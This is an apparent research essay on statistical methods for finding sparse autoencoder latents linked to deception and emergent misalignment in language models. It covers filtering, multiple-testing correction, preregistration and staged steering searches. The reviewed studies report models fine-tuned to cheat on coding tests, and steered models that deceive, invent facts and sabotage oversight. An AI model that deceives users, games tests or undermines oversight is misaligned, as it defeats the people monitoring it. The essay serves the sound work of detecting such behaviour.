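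In the earlier example of 32,768 latents, 328 are related to deception, and Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) at an FDR of 5% finds 145 of them with 100 transcripts of each kind. If a filter first removes half of the unrelated latents and none of the related ones, BH finds about 175. If the filter removes half of all latents at random, BH finds only about 72, because half of the related latents are gone. A filter that halves the pool has to keep about 86% of the related latents for BH to find as many as it does without the filter.

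Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010), in *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*, measured the gain from filtering on 12,625 genes in 79 leukaemia patients, looking for genes whose activity differed between patients with and without a certain mutation. Removing the genes that varied least across all patients increased the number of discoveries by up to 50%. Removing the genes with the lowest average activity worked much worse, and removing more than a quarter of all genes this way produced fewer discoveries than not filtering. Their equipment gave a wide range of readings even for inactive genes, so a low average was a poor guide to which genes to drop.

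### The condition for safe filtering

For candidates unrelated to the label, the filter statistic must be independent of the later test statistic. A latent's variance across all transcripts meets this condition in a permutation test, because shuffling the labels changes the measured difference between deceptive and honest transcripts but not the variance. A variance filter therefore keeps the same latents after every shuffle, and their p-values remain valid.

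For related candidates, the filter statistic and the test statistic should depend on each other. A latent that differs greatly between the groups also tends to vary more overall, so a variance filter is more likely to keep it. *Filtering, FDR and power* (van Iterson, Boer and Menezes, 2010) states that the multiple-testing correction is biased unless the filter is equally likely to remove unrelated candidates at every p-value.

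Ignoring the labels does not always make a filter valid. Bourgon and colleagues describe a researcher who sorts the samples into two clusters without looking at the labels, then keeps the genes that differ most between the clusters. If some genes differ strongly between the real groups, the clusters will closely match those groups, and the filter effectively repeats the test. Filtering can also change how the surviving candidates depend on one another, which matters for BH. Applying maxT to the survivors avoids that problem, provided the filter gives the same result however the labels are shuffled.

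### Activity, frequency and correlation

A filter on overall activity meets the condition if it uses each latent's average over all transcripts, but not if it uses separate averages for each group and keeps latents that are active in at least one. Suppose all latents are unrelated to deception and have the same true average, and the filter keeps those whose measured average in either group is at least two standard errors above it. A latent with a high average in one group usually has a lower average in the other, so about 35% of the latents kept would pass a test for a difference between the groups at p < 0.05.

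Even a valid activity filter can discard the latents that matter most. Suppose the "deception" latent has a value of 5 in 15 of the 100 deceptive transcripts and zero in all other transcripts. Its p-value is about 0.00003, low enough to pass BH in the example above. But its average across all transcripts is only 0.375, so an activity filter would rank it below a grammar latent with a value of about 1 in every transcript. Enkhbayar's selection of the 512 most active latents would also rank the grammar latent higher. A variance filter would rank the "deception" latent above the grammar latent, because its variance is 1.7, compared with 0.09 for a grammar latent with a standard deviation of 0.3.

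Firing frequency, the share of transcripts in which a latent is active, is also a valid filter if the researcher measures it without using the labels. Some latents are too rare to pass the test. With 100 transcripts of each kind, a latent that is active in only five cannot get a p-value below about 0.06, even if all five are deceptive. *RNA-Seq workflow*, a guide to measuring gene activity, recommends excluding rarely detected genes for the same reason. However, a latent that is active in 18 deceptive transcripts and no honest ones has a p-value of about 0.000003, and a filter that required activity in 10% of the 200 transcripts would remove it. The researcher should therefore base the cut-off on the smallest number of active transcripts that could give a significant result. The researcher should also measure frequency on transcripts in which the model could have deceived someone, because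 a latent for deception may almost never be active on ordinary web pages.

Filtering by correlation with the label fails the condition completely, because the test uses that same correlation. Suppose none of the 32,768 latents is related to deception, and a researcher keeps the 1,000 with the strongest correlations, positive or negative. Their p-values will all be below roughly 0.03. If the researcher then applies BH at 5% to these 1,000 as if they were the whole pool, all of them will pass, and all will be false positives. This filter is safe only if the researcher computes the correlations on one set of transcripts and runs the test on another.

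### Selecting by label

Labels are cheap enough to use as a filter. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The filter meets the independence condition if the labels come from other texts and the researcher chooses the relevant ones before seeing any results. It fails if the labelling model sees the study's own transcripts. The model could then label a latent "deception" because its highest values happen to fall on deceptive transcripts, which is the same chance pattern that gives the latent a low p-value.

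A valid label filter still loses power if the labels are wrong, and many labels are too broad. If a latent responds only to betrayal in love stories, the label "deception" predicts activation on far too many texts. A test on random sentences is unlikely to reveal this, because few of them involve deception. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) therefore look for close negatives, which are sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the latent. In this example, a sentence about tax fraud would show that the label is too broad. They report that close negatives refute generated labels more effectively and reveal biases in existing methods.

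Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested latents that researchers might call "reasoning features". In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 latents most strongly associated with written-out reasoning rather than ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words that activated each latent into text without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became more active, depending on the combination. This range is probably somewhat too high, because it includes small effects and uses the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. The range is 29% to 75% for the 14 combinations in the main results when only effects of at least half a standard deviation are counted.

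For 248 of the remaining latents, Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each one responded to and wrote counterexamples. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it pushed the latent above half of its highest activation on the reasoning texts, and a paraphrase of real reasoning counted if the latent stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. None of the latents qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down". This is a strong reason not to trust contrasts between two kinds of text, but a test that rejects every candidate also needs a positive control, such as an artificial signal known to track reasoning, to show that something can pass it.

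A latent with a high-scoring label can also fail to activate on many texts similar to those that activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define sensitivity as the probability that a latent activates on such similar texts. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating texts for each latent, without a label, and had it write ten similar ones. Of 1,347 latents in Gemma 2 2B with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth.

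With only ten texts per latent, some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A latent with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, but would almost never score 0.2 or less. The generated texts seem to have been fair tests. In a blind check, people rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million.

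Tian and colleagues had to exclude latents with fewer than 15 activating texts in two million tokens, and latents that often stopped activating when the texts were shortened. These filters removed 79% of the latents sampled from the largest SAEs. The sensitivity of rare latents, which may include those for deception, is therefore unknown. Even a good label score is weak evidence, because Korznikov and colleagues obtained similar scores from partly randomised SAEs.

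A researcher can use labels without relying on them completely by splitting the error rate between latents with relevant labels and the rest. Suppose 200 of the 32,768 latents have labels about deception. The researcher can apply a Bonferroni correction at 2.5% to each group, which keeps the overall FWER at 5%. With 100 transcripts of each kind and a true difference of half a standard deviation, a single correction across all the latents gives 10% power. Splitting the error rate raises power to 38% for the labelled latents and lowers it only to 8% for the rest.

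### The garden of forking paths

A researcher who chooses filters, graders and thresholds after seeing the data can run a single test and still have the false positive rate of several. For example, suppose a researcher sees that a latent is slightly more active in deceptive transcripts and runs a one-sided test for an increase at p < 0.05. If the researcher would have tested for a decrease had the latent been less active, the false positive rate is 10%. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this problem the garden of forking paths. A researcher can report every test and still have this problem, because the extra tests are ones they would have run if the data had been different.

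These analysis choices can have large effects on results in misalignment research. In their paper *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) re-scored the same answers from fine-tuned models and found misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the grading model and on whether scores exactly at the threshold counted.

The filter's cut-off is another choice that can affect the results. Bourgon and colleagues recommend plotting the number of discoveries against the share of genes removed, which helps in understanding a filter. But if the researcher picks the cut-off with the most discoveries, the filter is no longer independent of the test results, so the plot should come from an earlier dataset.

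Preregistration fixes these choices before the researcher sees the data. The researcher files a dated description of the analysis that nobody can change later. With language models, a researcher can easily undermine this by accident, by generating transcripts and looking at them before filing the plan. It is safer if a colleague generates the transcripts after the filing date, using new prompts. A preregistered rule can still be bad, but readers can see that the results did not shape it.

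### A model inclusion rule

The example rule below is for an SAE latent that supposedly tracks deception in one model organism. Its numbers suit an SAE with 32,768 latents and would need adjusting for other cases.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Claim | The latent is more active in this model's deceptive answers than in its honest ones |
| Data | 1,000 deceptive and 1,000 honest transcripts, matched for topic and generated after the filing date |
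| Filter | Active in at least 25 of the 2,000 transcripts, counted without the labels |
| Statistic | Average activation over the answer, compared between groups in standard deviations |
| Threshold | maxT at an FWER of 5%, with 10,000 shuffles of whole transcripts |
| Minimum effect | 0.3 standard deviations. For latents active in under 5% of transcripts, at least 90% of those transcripts must be deceptive instead |
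| Replications | Two new sets of scenarios of the same size, each with the same direction, p < 0.05 and the same minimum effect |
| Baseline | A larger difference on the new sets than the best of 32,768 random directions, selected by the same search and set to be active equally often |
| Ties | Latents whose activations correlate above 0.9 count as one finding. Report the most frequently active one, or the lowest-numbered if they are equal |
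| Nothing passes | Report the empty result without loosening any threshold. Any further search is exploratory |

With this much data, a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations would pass even a Bonferroni correction, so the minimum effect is the stricter requirement. The minimum effect needs the exception for rare latents because a latent that is active in 4% of deceptive transcripts and no honest ones differs by only 0.29 standard deviations between the two groups. Without the exception, the minimum effect would act as an undeclared filter against rarely active latents.

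The minimum applies to measured differences, which vary by chance. A latent with a true difference of exactly 0.3 would meet the minimum about half the time in each dataset, and only about one time in eight in all three. A latent with a true difference of 0.4 would meet it in all three 96% of the time. So if no latent passes, the SAE probably has none with a true difference of 0.4 or more, except any that failed the frequency filter or the baseline.

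Because the threshold controls the family-wise error rate (FWER), the researcher can choose to report only the most alarming of the accepted latents without raising that rate. The rule supports only the correlation claim. A causal claim would need a similar rule for steering or ablation, with the steering strengths written down in advance.

Behavioural measures also need a minimum effect, which should be set using the scores of harmless models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and their grader scored 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned. A rule that called every model above 5% misaligned would have flagged this model for its aesthetic preferences.

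### Choosing the error level by its costs

The 5% in the model rule is a convention. For a shortlist, the researcher can work out a better level by weighing the investigation wasted on a false alarm against the misalignment that a miss may leave undetected. If finding one real latent is worth as much as 20 investigations, the researcher should keep adding candidates until the next one has less than a 1 in 20 chance of being real.

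The table applies this to the example of 32,768 latents with 100 transcripts of each kind.

| Value of a real latent, in investigations | Best threshold | Real latents found | False alarms | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | p < 0.0011 | 199 | 36 | 15% |
| 5 | p < 0.0041 | 245 | 133 | 35% |
| 20 | p < 0.015 | 284 | 489 | 63% |
| 100 | p < 0.050 | 309 | 1,609 | 84% |

If missing a real latent would be very harmful, a list of mostly false candidates can be the right choice. When finding a real latent is worth 100 investigations, the best threshold is about p < 0.05, uncorrected. These figures depend on 1% of the latents being real and on somebody investigating all 1,918 candidates carefully. A team that can investigate only 50 should take the 50 with the lowest p-values. A miss also matters less if another monitor would probably catch the same behaviour.

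Errors have different consequences once a researcher publishes a claim. Gupta and colleagues discuss the argument that demanding strong evidence is dangerous when the risks are catastrophic, since calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. They accept that weak evidence can justify monitoring and further investigation, but object to describing it as settled, because false claims divert limited safety resources and damage the field's credibility. A latent can therefore belong on a shortlist with an FDR of 63% even when the evidence is far too weak for a paper to call it a sign of deception.

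### Do fixed rules stifle discovery?

Researchers often find things they were not looking for, and a rule written in advance could exclude those findings. If OpenAI's researchers had considered only latents labelled "deception", they would have missed the "toxic persona" latent. A preregistered rule can also prove unsuitable, for example if the model deceives in only 50 of the planned 1,000 transcripts.

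Filters and inclusion rules need to be fixed in advance only for confirmatory claims, meaning claims that a candidate has passed a test. In exploratory work, researchers can change filters, read transcripts and follow hunches, as long as they present the results as hypotheses. Gupta and colleagues agree that exploration is valuable, and they object to researchers presenting exploratory findings as confirmed. If an unexpected latent looks promising, the researcher can write a rule for it and test the latent on new transcripts. If a rule proves unworkable, the researcher can change it, report the change and collect new data.

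New data are easy to get when testing a claim about one model, but testing a claim about misaligned models in general requires new models. A misaligned model used to find candidates can't also be used to confirm them, so the researcher should set some models aside before the search begins.

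## Staged selection: from millions of latents to a few

Steering every latent in an SAE would take far too long. Vetter and colleagues needed 40 to 90 minutes to steer one latent at one strength in their smaller models and grade the 240 answers, and three to five hours in Gemma 3 27B. Running these experiments one at a time for all 131,000 latents in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B would take 10 to 22 years. Researchers therefore search in stages. Screening is a quick first pass that shortens the list, and confirmation is a stricter test of the remaining latents on fresh data.

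### A search in three stages

Suppose an SAE has 100,000 latents, and 100 of them can make a model deceive its users. A researcher ranks the latents by how much their activation rose when fine-tuning made the model deceptive, and keeps the top 1,000, which include 60 of the 100 that can cause deception. The researcher then steers each of the 1,000 on fresh prompts and keeps those with p < 0.01. Finally, the researcher steers the remaining latents on another new set of prompts and keeps those with p < 0.05. Both steering tests have a power of 0.8.

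| Stage | Real latents left | False latents left | Real latents lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 99,900 | – |
| Screening by activation | 60 | 940 | 40 |
| Steering, p < 0.01 | 48 | 9.4 | 12 |
| Replication, p < 0.05 | 38 | 0.5 | 10 |

Only about 1% of the latents on the final list are false positives, but the list lacks 62 of the 100 real ones. Screening removed 40 of those before the steering tests, so even with perfect power at both later stages, the list would contain only 60 real latents.

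The figure of 0.5 false latents assumes that the two steering tests make independent errors. If half of the 9.4 false latents passed because of a grader error that also affects the new prompts, they will pass again, and the final list will contain about five false latents, or 11%.

Keeping a longer shortlist loses fewer real latents. The next table assumes that screening scores follow a normal distribution and that real latents score 2.6 standard deviations higher on average than the others, so 60 real latents rank in the top 1,000.

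| Latents kept by screening | Real latents among them | Real latents at the end | False latents at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 37 | 24 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 38 | 0.5 |
| 5,000 | 83 | 53 | 2.5 |
| 20,000 | 96 | 61 | 10 |

Going from 200 latents to 1,000 takes about 54 extra steering experiments for each additional real latent. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 takes about 270 each, and from 5,000 to 20,000 about 1,800. Improving the screening score can take less work. If real latents scored 3 standard deviations higher instead of 2.6, the top 1,000 would contain 74 of them. Attribution may be a better score, since it gave Dupre la Tour and Mossing a better shortlist than activation differences did.

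In practice, the researcher does not know how many real latents the screening missed, and checking a random sample of the discarded ones reveals little. In this example, a sample of 1,000 from the 99,000 discarded latents would contain 0.4 real ones on average, and finding none would be compatible with almost 300 missed latents. Steering the latents just below the cut-off is more informative. Those ranked 1,001 to 2,000 include about ten real ones, enough to show that the shortlist was too short.

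### Splitting the data

Data splitting, choosing candidates on one part of the data and testing them on another, prevents the double dipping described earlier. If the screening above had also been a steering test and the researcher had reused its answers in the second stage, all 940 false latents would have passed again at p < 0.01.

But splitting the data reduces power, as it did when a latent had to pass in both halves. Suppose a researcher has 200 deceptive and 200 honest transcripts, and a real latent is 0.4 standard deviations more active in the deceptive ones. A one-sided Bonferroni test of all 100,000 latents on all the transcripts finds this latent 19% of the time. If the researcher instead picks the top 1,000 latents on half of the transcripts and tests those 1,000 on the other half with a Bonferroni correction, the procedure finds it only 10% of the time.

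Correcting for all the candidates is therefore better when the researcher can count them and both stages measure the same thing. Splitting is better when the choices can't be counted, for example because the researcher read transcripts and changed the definition of deception along the way. Splitting also gives an estimate of the effect without the winner's curse. If the second stage is a steering experiment, the researcher needs new answers anyway, so writing new prompts adds little work.

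The held-out prompts have to be more than rewordings of the screening prompts. If the screening prompts include a question about becoming ruler of the world, a question about becoming emperor belongs with them, not in the held-out set. Held-out prompts also become less useful as a test with repeated use. A researcher who tries ten shortlists on them and reports the best one has used them for selection.

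### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Wang and colleagues started with the 2.1 million latents of their SAE for GPT-4o. They used nine misaligned versions of the model, eight fine-tuned on obviously incorrect advice and one on insecure code. For each latent, they calculated the increase in average activation on 44 evaluation prompts from the original model to each misaligned version, then averaged this increase over the nine versions. They shortlisted the 1,000 latents with the largest average increases.

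They then steered the original GPT-4o along each of the 1,000 latents at a strength of 0.4, measured relative to the typical size of activations in that layer, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of these, they tried 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and used the highest that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. They kept the ten latents with the strongest effects. This took 1,600 combinations of latent and strength, whereas trying every strength on all 1,000 latents would have taken 15,000. But because the second screen used a single strength, it could have eliminated a latent that produces gibberish at 0.4 but malicious answers at 0.2, or one that needs 0.6.

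The ranking and the steering used the same 44 prompts. This is less serious than reusing the same answers, because steering produces new ones. A latent whose activation rose by chance therefore has no particular advantage in the steering test. But the reuse leaves open whether the effects extend to other questions. Five of the 44 prompts concern power, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A latent that produced malicious answers only to those five would score 11%.

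The procedure also doesn't control its error rate. It takes the best 40 latents and then the best ten, so it would return ten even if none had any effect. The measured effects of the ten are probably somewhat inflated, since the same steering results seem to have been used to choose them.

However, further results from Wang and colleagues make chance an unlikely explanation for the main findings. When they repeated the ranking on 100 examples from each of the nine fine-tuning datasets instead of the 44 prompts, eight of the ten latents remained in the top 1,000, and the four strongest ranked between 45th and 73rd. This check repeated only the screening, and with the same models, but it shows that the shortlist did not depend on the 44 prompts. When they steered on a broader set of prompts, different latents caused different kinds of misbehaviour. For example, the "toxic persona" latent led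 to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors.

The most independent check, which uses neither the 44 prompts nor a grader, measures how well the original GPT-4o predicts the text of the fine-tuning datasets when steered along the "toxic persona" latent. Wang and colleagues found that steering improved its predictions on all the datasets of incorrect advice and worsened them on almost all the datasets of correct advice. This suggests that fine-tuning on bad advice activates the latent because activating it makes the bad advice easier to predict.

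The ranks of the ten latents give a rough idea of what the screening missed. If rank within the top 1,000 made no difference, their average rank would be about 500, with a standard deviation of 91. Their actual average is 229, and the lowest-ranked is 573rd, so there may be few equally strong latents just beyond the cut-off. OpenAI applied the same cut-off to the latents whose activation fell, but that shortlist was probably too short, because two of the ten that best restored good behaviour ranked 860th and 950th.

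Wang and colleagues also found a "deception" latent in a smaller search. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating on coding tests. The model scored 0% on their main measure of misalignment, so they used three other evaluations. One measures how often the model confidently answers questions that require tools it doesn't have. Among the 100 latents they shortlisted, one was active in conversations where one character lies to another, and steering with it produced the second-largest increase in these false answers. Steering with this latent also made the model more likely to sabotage oversight and invent facts. The "toxic persona" latent did not increase the false answers about tools. The study is preliminary, but it shows that a staged search finds latents for the behaviour it measures and can miss those for other kinds of misalignment.

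This is a problem when researchers don't yet know what a model does wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy because they already knew the misbehaviour and a grader could recognise it. Without a known misbehaviour to grade, researchers can still rank latents on the fine-tuning data and read their labels, but they have no behaviour to count in the steering stage.

### Choosing by label before steering

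Steering 1,000 latents in each of four models was impractical, so Vetter and colleagues first used labels to shorten the list. For medicine, law and security, they compared a model fine-tuned on harmful advice with one fine-tuned on good advice from the same field, and took the 200 latents whose activation increased most in the harmful version. They then read the labels and prioritized latents about jailbreaks, toxicity, manipulation or sarcasm, and those that appeared in several fields. This left 25 to 39 latents per model, 126 in total. Steering with 25 of them (20%) induced misalignment. The success rate ranged from four of 33 in Llama-3.1-8B to nine of 29 in Gemma 3 27B.

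Some of the 25 latents had only small effects, and the weakest produced 4.4% misaligned answers. The evaluation has eight questions with 30 answers each, so a latent that caused ten misaligned answers to a single question would score 4.2%. The eight steering questions are also probably not independent of the 44 prompts used for the ranking, since both sets come from Betley and colleagues' work.

Vetter and colleagues found no correlation in any of the models between the size of a latent's activation increase and the effect of steering with it. In Gemma 2 9B, a latent for sarcastic praise ranked in the top five by activation increase in all three fields, and steering with it produced 10% misaligned answers. A latent for megalomaniacal declarations ranked 174th, 74th and 330th, but steering with it produced 36%.

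Screening by activation may still be useful despite this result. All the latents in the comparison had already passed the screening and had suitable labels, and a correlation that exists across a whole SAE can disappear in such a narrow group. The ten latents in GPT-4o did tend to rank near the top of their longer list. A researcher would have to steer some latents from outside the top 200 to find out whether the top 200 are better than the rest.

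A stricter screening rule that required a place in the top 200 in all three fields, as a form of replication, would have kept only 12 of the 25 successful latents. It would have excluded the strongest latent in Qwen2.5-7B, which ranked 107th for law but 645th for medicine and 1,430th for security. Four of the 25 became less active in one of the fields, so a latent can cause misalignment when steered without having contributed much to the misalignment of a particular fine-tuned model.

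### A comparison with random latents

To check whether the labels had helped, Vetter and colleagues steered 50 random latents per model from the same pool of highly ranked latents. For each latent, they recorded the highest share of misaligned answers at any steering strength that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. The table gives their reported averages.

| Model | Latents chosen by label | Random latents | Difference in percentage points |
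|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% | 4.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.22% | 0.06% | 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.28% | 0.20% | 3.08 |

Overall, the chosen latents did better by 3.27 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.97 to 4.70. A permutation test that allowed for differences between models gave p < 0.001. The overall difference is exactly the average of the three differences in the table, so the comparison seems to leave out Gemma 3 27B, which had the most successful latents.

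Drawing the random latents from the same pool was a good decision, because random latents from the whole SAE would have differed from the chosen ones in both activation and label. It would then have been unclear which difference mattered.

But the chosen latents probably got a more thorough search. Vetter and colleagues tested additional intermediate strengths for latents that looked promising, but mention none for the random ones. Luck from trying more strengths can't explain much of the gap. An average of 0.06% over 50 latents corresponds to about seven misaligned answers among 12,000. Even if testing twice as many strengths had doubled that average, it would be only 0.12%.

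The limit on incoherence could introduce more bias. Nine of the 25 successful latents had their best result when between 9% and 10% of answers were incoherent, just under the 10% limit. If the true rate at some strength is 12%, a sample of 240 answers will still meet the limit about 20% of the time. With three such strengths, the chance that at least one meets it is about 49%. A finer search is also more likely to find a narrow range in which steering is strong enough to cause misalignment but too weak to garble the answers. Some random latents may have such a range between the strengths tested.

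The unequal search therefore probably exaggerates the labels' advantage, but it is unlikely to explain latents that made a third of the answers misaligned.

The random latents also help estimate how many good candidates the labels missed. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, their average of 0.06% means that none can have scored much above 3%. With no clear success among 100 random latents, up to 3% of the pool could still be effective. Each model's pool contains 200 to 600 latents, depending on how much the three fields overlap, so as many as 6 to 18 could be effective. Vetter and colleagues found seven in Gemma 2 9B and four in Llama-3.1-8B, so they may have missed more than they found.

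Work on GPT-4o provides some evidence that selecting latents by label misses relevant ones. Wang and colleagues steered with the latents before interpreting them, and their final ten include latents for understatement, first-person narrative and miscellaneous fiction. Selecting by label would probably have excluded all three. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their selection was subjective and could overlook latents whose labels have no obvious connection to misalignment.

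### Latents that also rise after good advice

In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) describe a similar search that they began before learning of OpenAI's study. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice and measured activations at the last token before the model's reply. At each layer, they subtracted the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's to get a direction of change. They then selected the 200 latents out of 131,072 whose directions had the highest cosine similarity with this change.

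To narrow these down, Arditi and Chen had Anthropic's Claude label each latent and rate its relevance to misalignment from 0 to 10. They also steered with each latent on 32 multiple-choice questions, such as whether to return a lost wallet, and measured the probability the model gave to the misaligned option. This is much faster than grading written answers, but a latent that makes the model prefer the letter A can also score well unless the misaligned options are balanced between A and B. From these results, they picked ten latents per model that they found particularly interesting.

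The ten Llama latents have cosine similarities of 0.079 to 0.134 with the direction of change. These values are small, but unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in the model's 4,096-dimensional activation space. The best of 131,072 random directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.07. The strongest of the ten latents are well above this level, but the weakest only just exceed it. The level expected by chance could be higher than 0.07, because real activations vary more in some directions than in others.

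Arditi and Chen compared their ten latents with 100 random ones from the whole SAE and found that the ten rose more after training on bad advice. This comparison is circular, because the ten came from a list of latents that had changed in that direction. In Llama, the ten latents also rose considerably after fine-tuning on good medical advice, although less than after bad advice. This result surprised Arditi and Chen, and it is more informative than the comparison with random latents.

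One possible explanation is that a chat model's original training suppresses such latents, and any further fine-tuning weakens the suppression a little. Whatever the reason, this increase affects the ranking. Suppose latent A rises by 0.50 after training on bad advice and by 0.45 after training on good advice, while latent B rises by 0.20 after bad advice and not at all after good advice. A researcher who compares the misaligned model with the original will rank A first, but one who compares it with the model trained on good advice will rank B first, because the difference is 0.20 for B and only 0.05 for A.

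Wang et al. and Arditi & Chen ranked latents against the original model, so their shortlists could include latents that reflect general effects of fine-tuning. Vetter et al. avoided this by ranking against a model trained on good advice. However, any random difference between the two training runs also affects their ranking, and they used only one random seed.

Arditi and Chen also tested their ten latents by setting them all to zero in the misaligned models. This ablation considerably reduced the rate of misaligned answers and left the answers coherent, but some misalignment remained. Ablating ten random latents from the same top 200 would have shown how much of the reduction depended on choosing those ten.

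The two studies of open models partly agree. Three of the four latents that Vetter and colleagues found effective in Llama are on the earlier list of ten, as is one of the five in Qwen. The two groups used the same SAEs but different training data and ranking methods. If both had drawn at random from the same 200 Llama latents, the probability of sharing at least three would be about 1 in 2,800. However, both groups were looking for labels about jailbreaks, manipulation and similar topics. If only 30 of the 200 had such labels, and both groups chose among those 30, the probability would be about 10%. The overlap is good evidence that these latents respond to several kinds of harmful fine-tuning, but much weaker evidence that they are the ones that matter most, because both groups may have overlooked the same latents.

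### Testing labels on held-out texts

HypotheSAEs, a method from outside misalignment research, separates selection from testing more clearly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces it to find which features of a text predict an outcome, such as whether people click on a headline.

The method uses an existing embedding model to turn each text into a list of 1,536 numbers, then trains an SAE on these lists. It then fits a regression that predicts the outcome from all the latents, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. The researcher adjusts the penalty until the desired number of latents remains. For each remaining latent, GPT-4o reads ten texts with high activation and ten with low activation and proposes a concept that separates them, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked". GPT-4o repeats this several times, and the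 method keeps the concept that best predicts activation on 200 further examples.

Finally, a second language model marks which held-out texts contain the concept, and the researcher tests whether these marks predict the outcome. This tests the concept as described in words as well as the latent behind it. The headline dataset has 8,800 pairs for training, 1,000 for choosing the SAE's settings and 4,400 for the final test.

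Movva and colleagues also prove how much predictive power can get lost between a latent and its label. Let the separation of a latent be the difference in average outcome between texts where it is active and texts where it is not, with outcomes between 0 and 1. Then

separation of the label ≥ separation of the latent − (1 − m)/q

Here *m* is the lower of two accuracy measures: the share of texts containing the concept that activate the latent, and the share of texts activating the latent that contain the concept. *q* is the smaller of the share of texts that don't activate the latent and the share that don't contain the concept.

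Suppose 70% of transcripts that activate the "deception" latent are deceptive, compared with 20% of the others, a separation of 0.5. If *m* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.9, the loss is at most 0.22, so the label must have a separation of at least 0.28. If *m* is 0.5 and *q* is still 0.9, the loss could be as large as 0.56, which is more than the latent's separation, so the label might predict nothing.

Across datasets of headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, 45 of 60 hypotheses were significant. The earlier methods that Movva and colleagues compared produced at most 24 significant hypotheses. At a 5% threshold, about three of 60 useless hypotheses would be significant by chance. The 15 that failed all came from latents that helped to predict the outcome in the training data, so a study that skipped the final test would have reported them too.

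The results concern prediction within each dataset, so they don't show that a shocked tone causes people to click, or that it predicts clicks on other websites.

This design is hard to copy for claims about misaligned models in general. Movva and colleagues could hold back thousands of headline pairs, but Vetter and colleagues had only three misaligned versions of each base model and used all of them to choose their latents.

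## Proxy indicators checked against few misaligned models

A proxy indicator has to work on models that nobody has examined yet, so its sample size is the number of models it was tested on, which is usually small. Six misaligned and six aligned models provide twelve observations, however many prompts the researcher runs, because extra prompts do not reduce the variation between models.

### How often a meaningless signal separates the models

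When a signal unrelated to misalignment is tested on six misaligned and six aligned models, each of the 924 possible sets of six is equally likely to get the six highest scores. The probability that the misaligned models all score above the aligned ones is therefore 1/924. Among 1,000 such signals, on average about one will separate the two groups perfectly, and if the signals are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one will. With ten models of each kind, the probability for a single signal falls to 1/184,756.

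| Models of each kind | Chance for one signal | Expected among 1,000 | Expected among 32,768 | Expected among 2.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 20 | 50 | 1,638 | 105,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 924 | 1.1 | 35 | 2,273 |
| 10 | 1 in 184,756 | 0.005 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 15 | 1 in 155 million | 0.000006 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

These figures double if the researcher would also have accepted a signal that is lower in every misaligned model. Signals that separate the two groups almost perfectly are more common. With six models of each kind, about eight of 1,000 meaningless signals will have an AUROC above 0.9.

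A candidate that perfectly separates misaligned models from aligned ones can pass a Bonferroni correction at 5% only if there are at least nine models of each kind when 1,000 candidates are tested, 11 when 32,768 are tested, and 15 when 2.1 million are tested. The groups don't have to be equal, which helps because aligned models are much easier to get. With three misaligned models and 100 aligned ones, a meaningless signal has a 1 in 176,851 chance of separating them perfectly, which is nearly as low as with ten of each.

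The calculation assumes that no two models have the same score. SAE latents are often zero, so ties will occur, but a tie between an aligned and a misaligned model prevents perfect separation, which makes accidental separators rarer. The more important assumption is that the models are exchangeable, meaning that for a meaningless signal every assignment of the scores to the models is equally likely. Suppose the twelve models come from three base models, with two misaligned and two aligned versions of each, and the signal depends on the base model. The labels are then exchangeable only within each base model, which leaves 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 arrangements instead of 924, and 1,000 meaningless signals could produce four or five perfect separators.

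Exchangeability also fails if the misaligned models share something besides misalignment, such as the breezy tone of their training data. An indicator of that tone would separate the misaligned models from the others, no matter how many models trained on such data were tested.

### The "toxic persona" latent as a detector

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously incorrect and subtly incorrect advice in eight fields, and on secure and insecure code, for a total of 17 harmful datasets and nine harmless ones. The "toxic persona" latent rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. If the comparison has one model for each dataset, a latent unrelated to misalignment would have a 1 in 3.1 million chance of doing this. OpenAI's SAE has 2.1 million latents, so on average 0.7 of them would separate the two groups perfectly by chance.

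But the researchers chose this latent by steering, not by how well it separated the models. They had first ranked latents using only nine of the misaligned models. The ranking did not use the eight models trained on subtly incorrect advice or the nine aligned models. A meaningless latent would have a 1 in 24,310 chance of separating those 17 models, so even among 1,000 shortlisted latents, the expected number that would do so is only 0.04.

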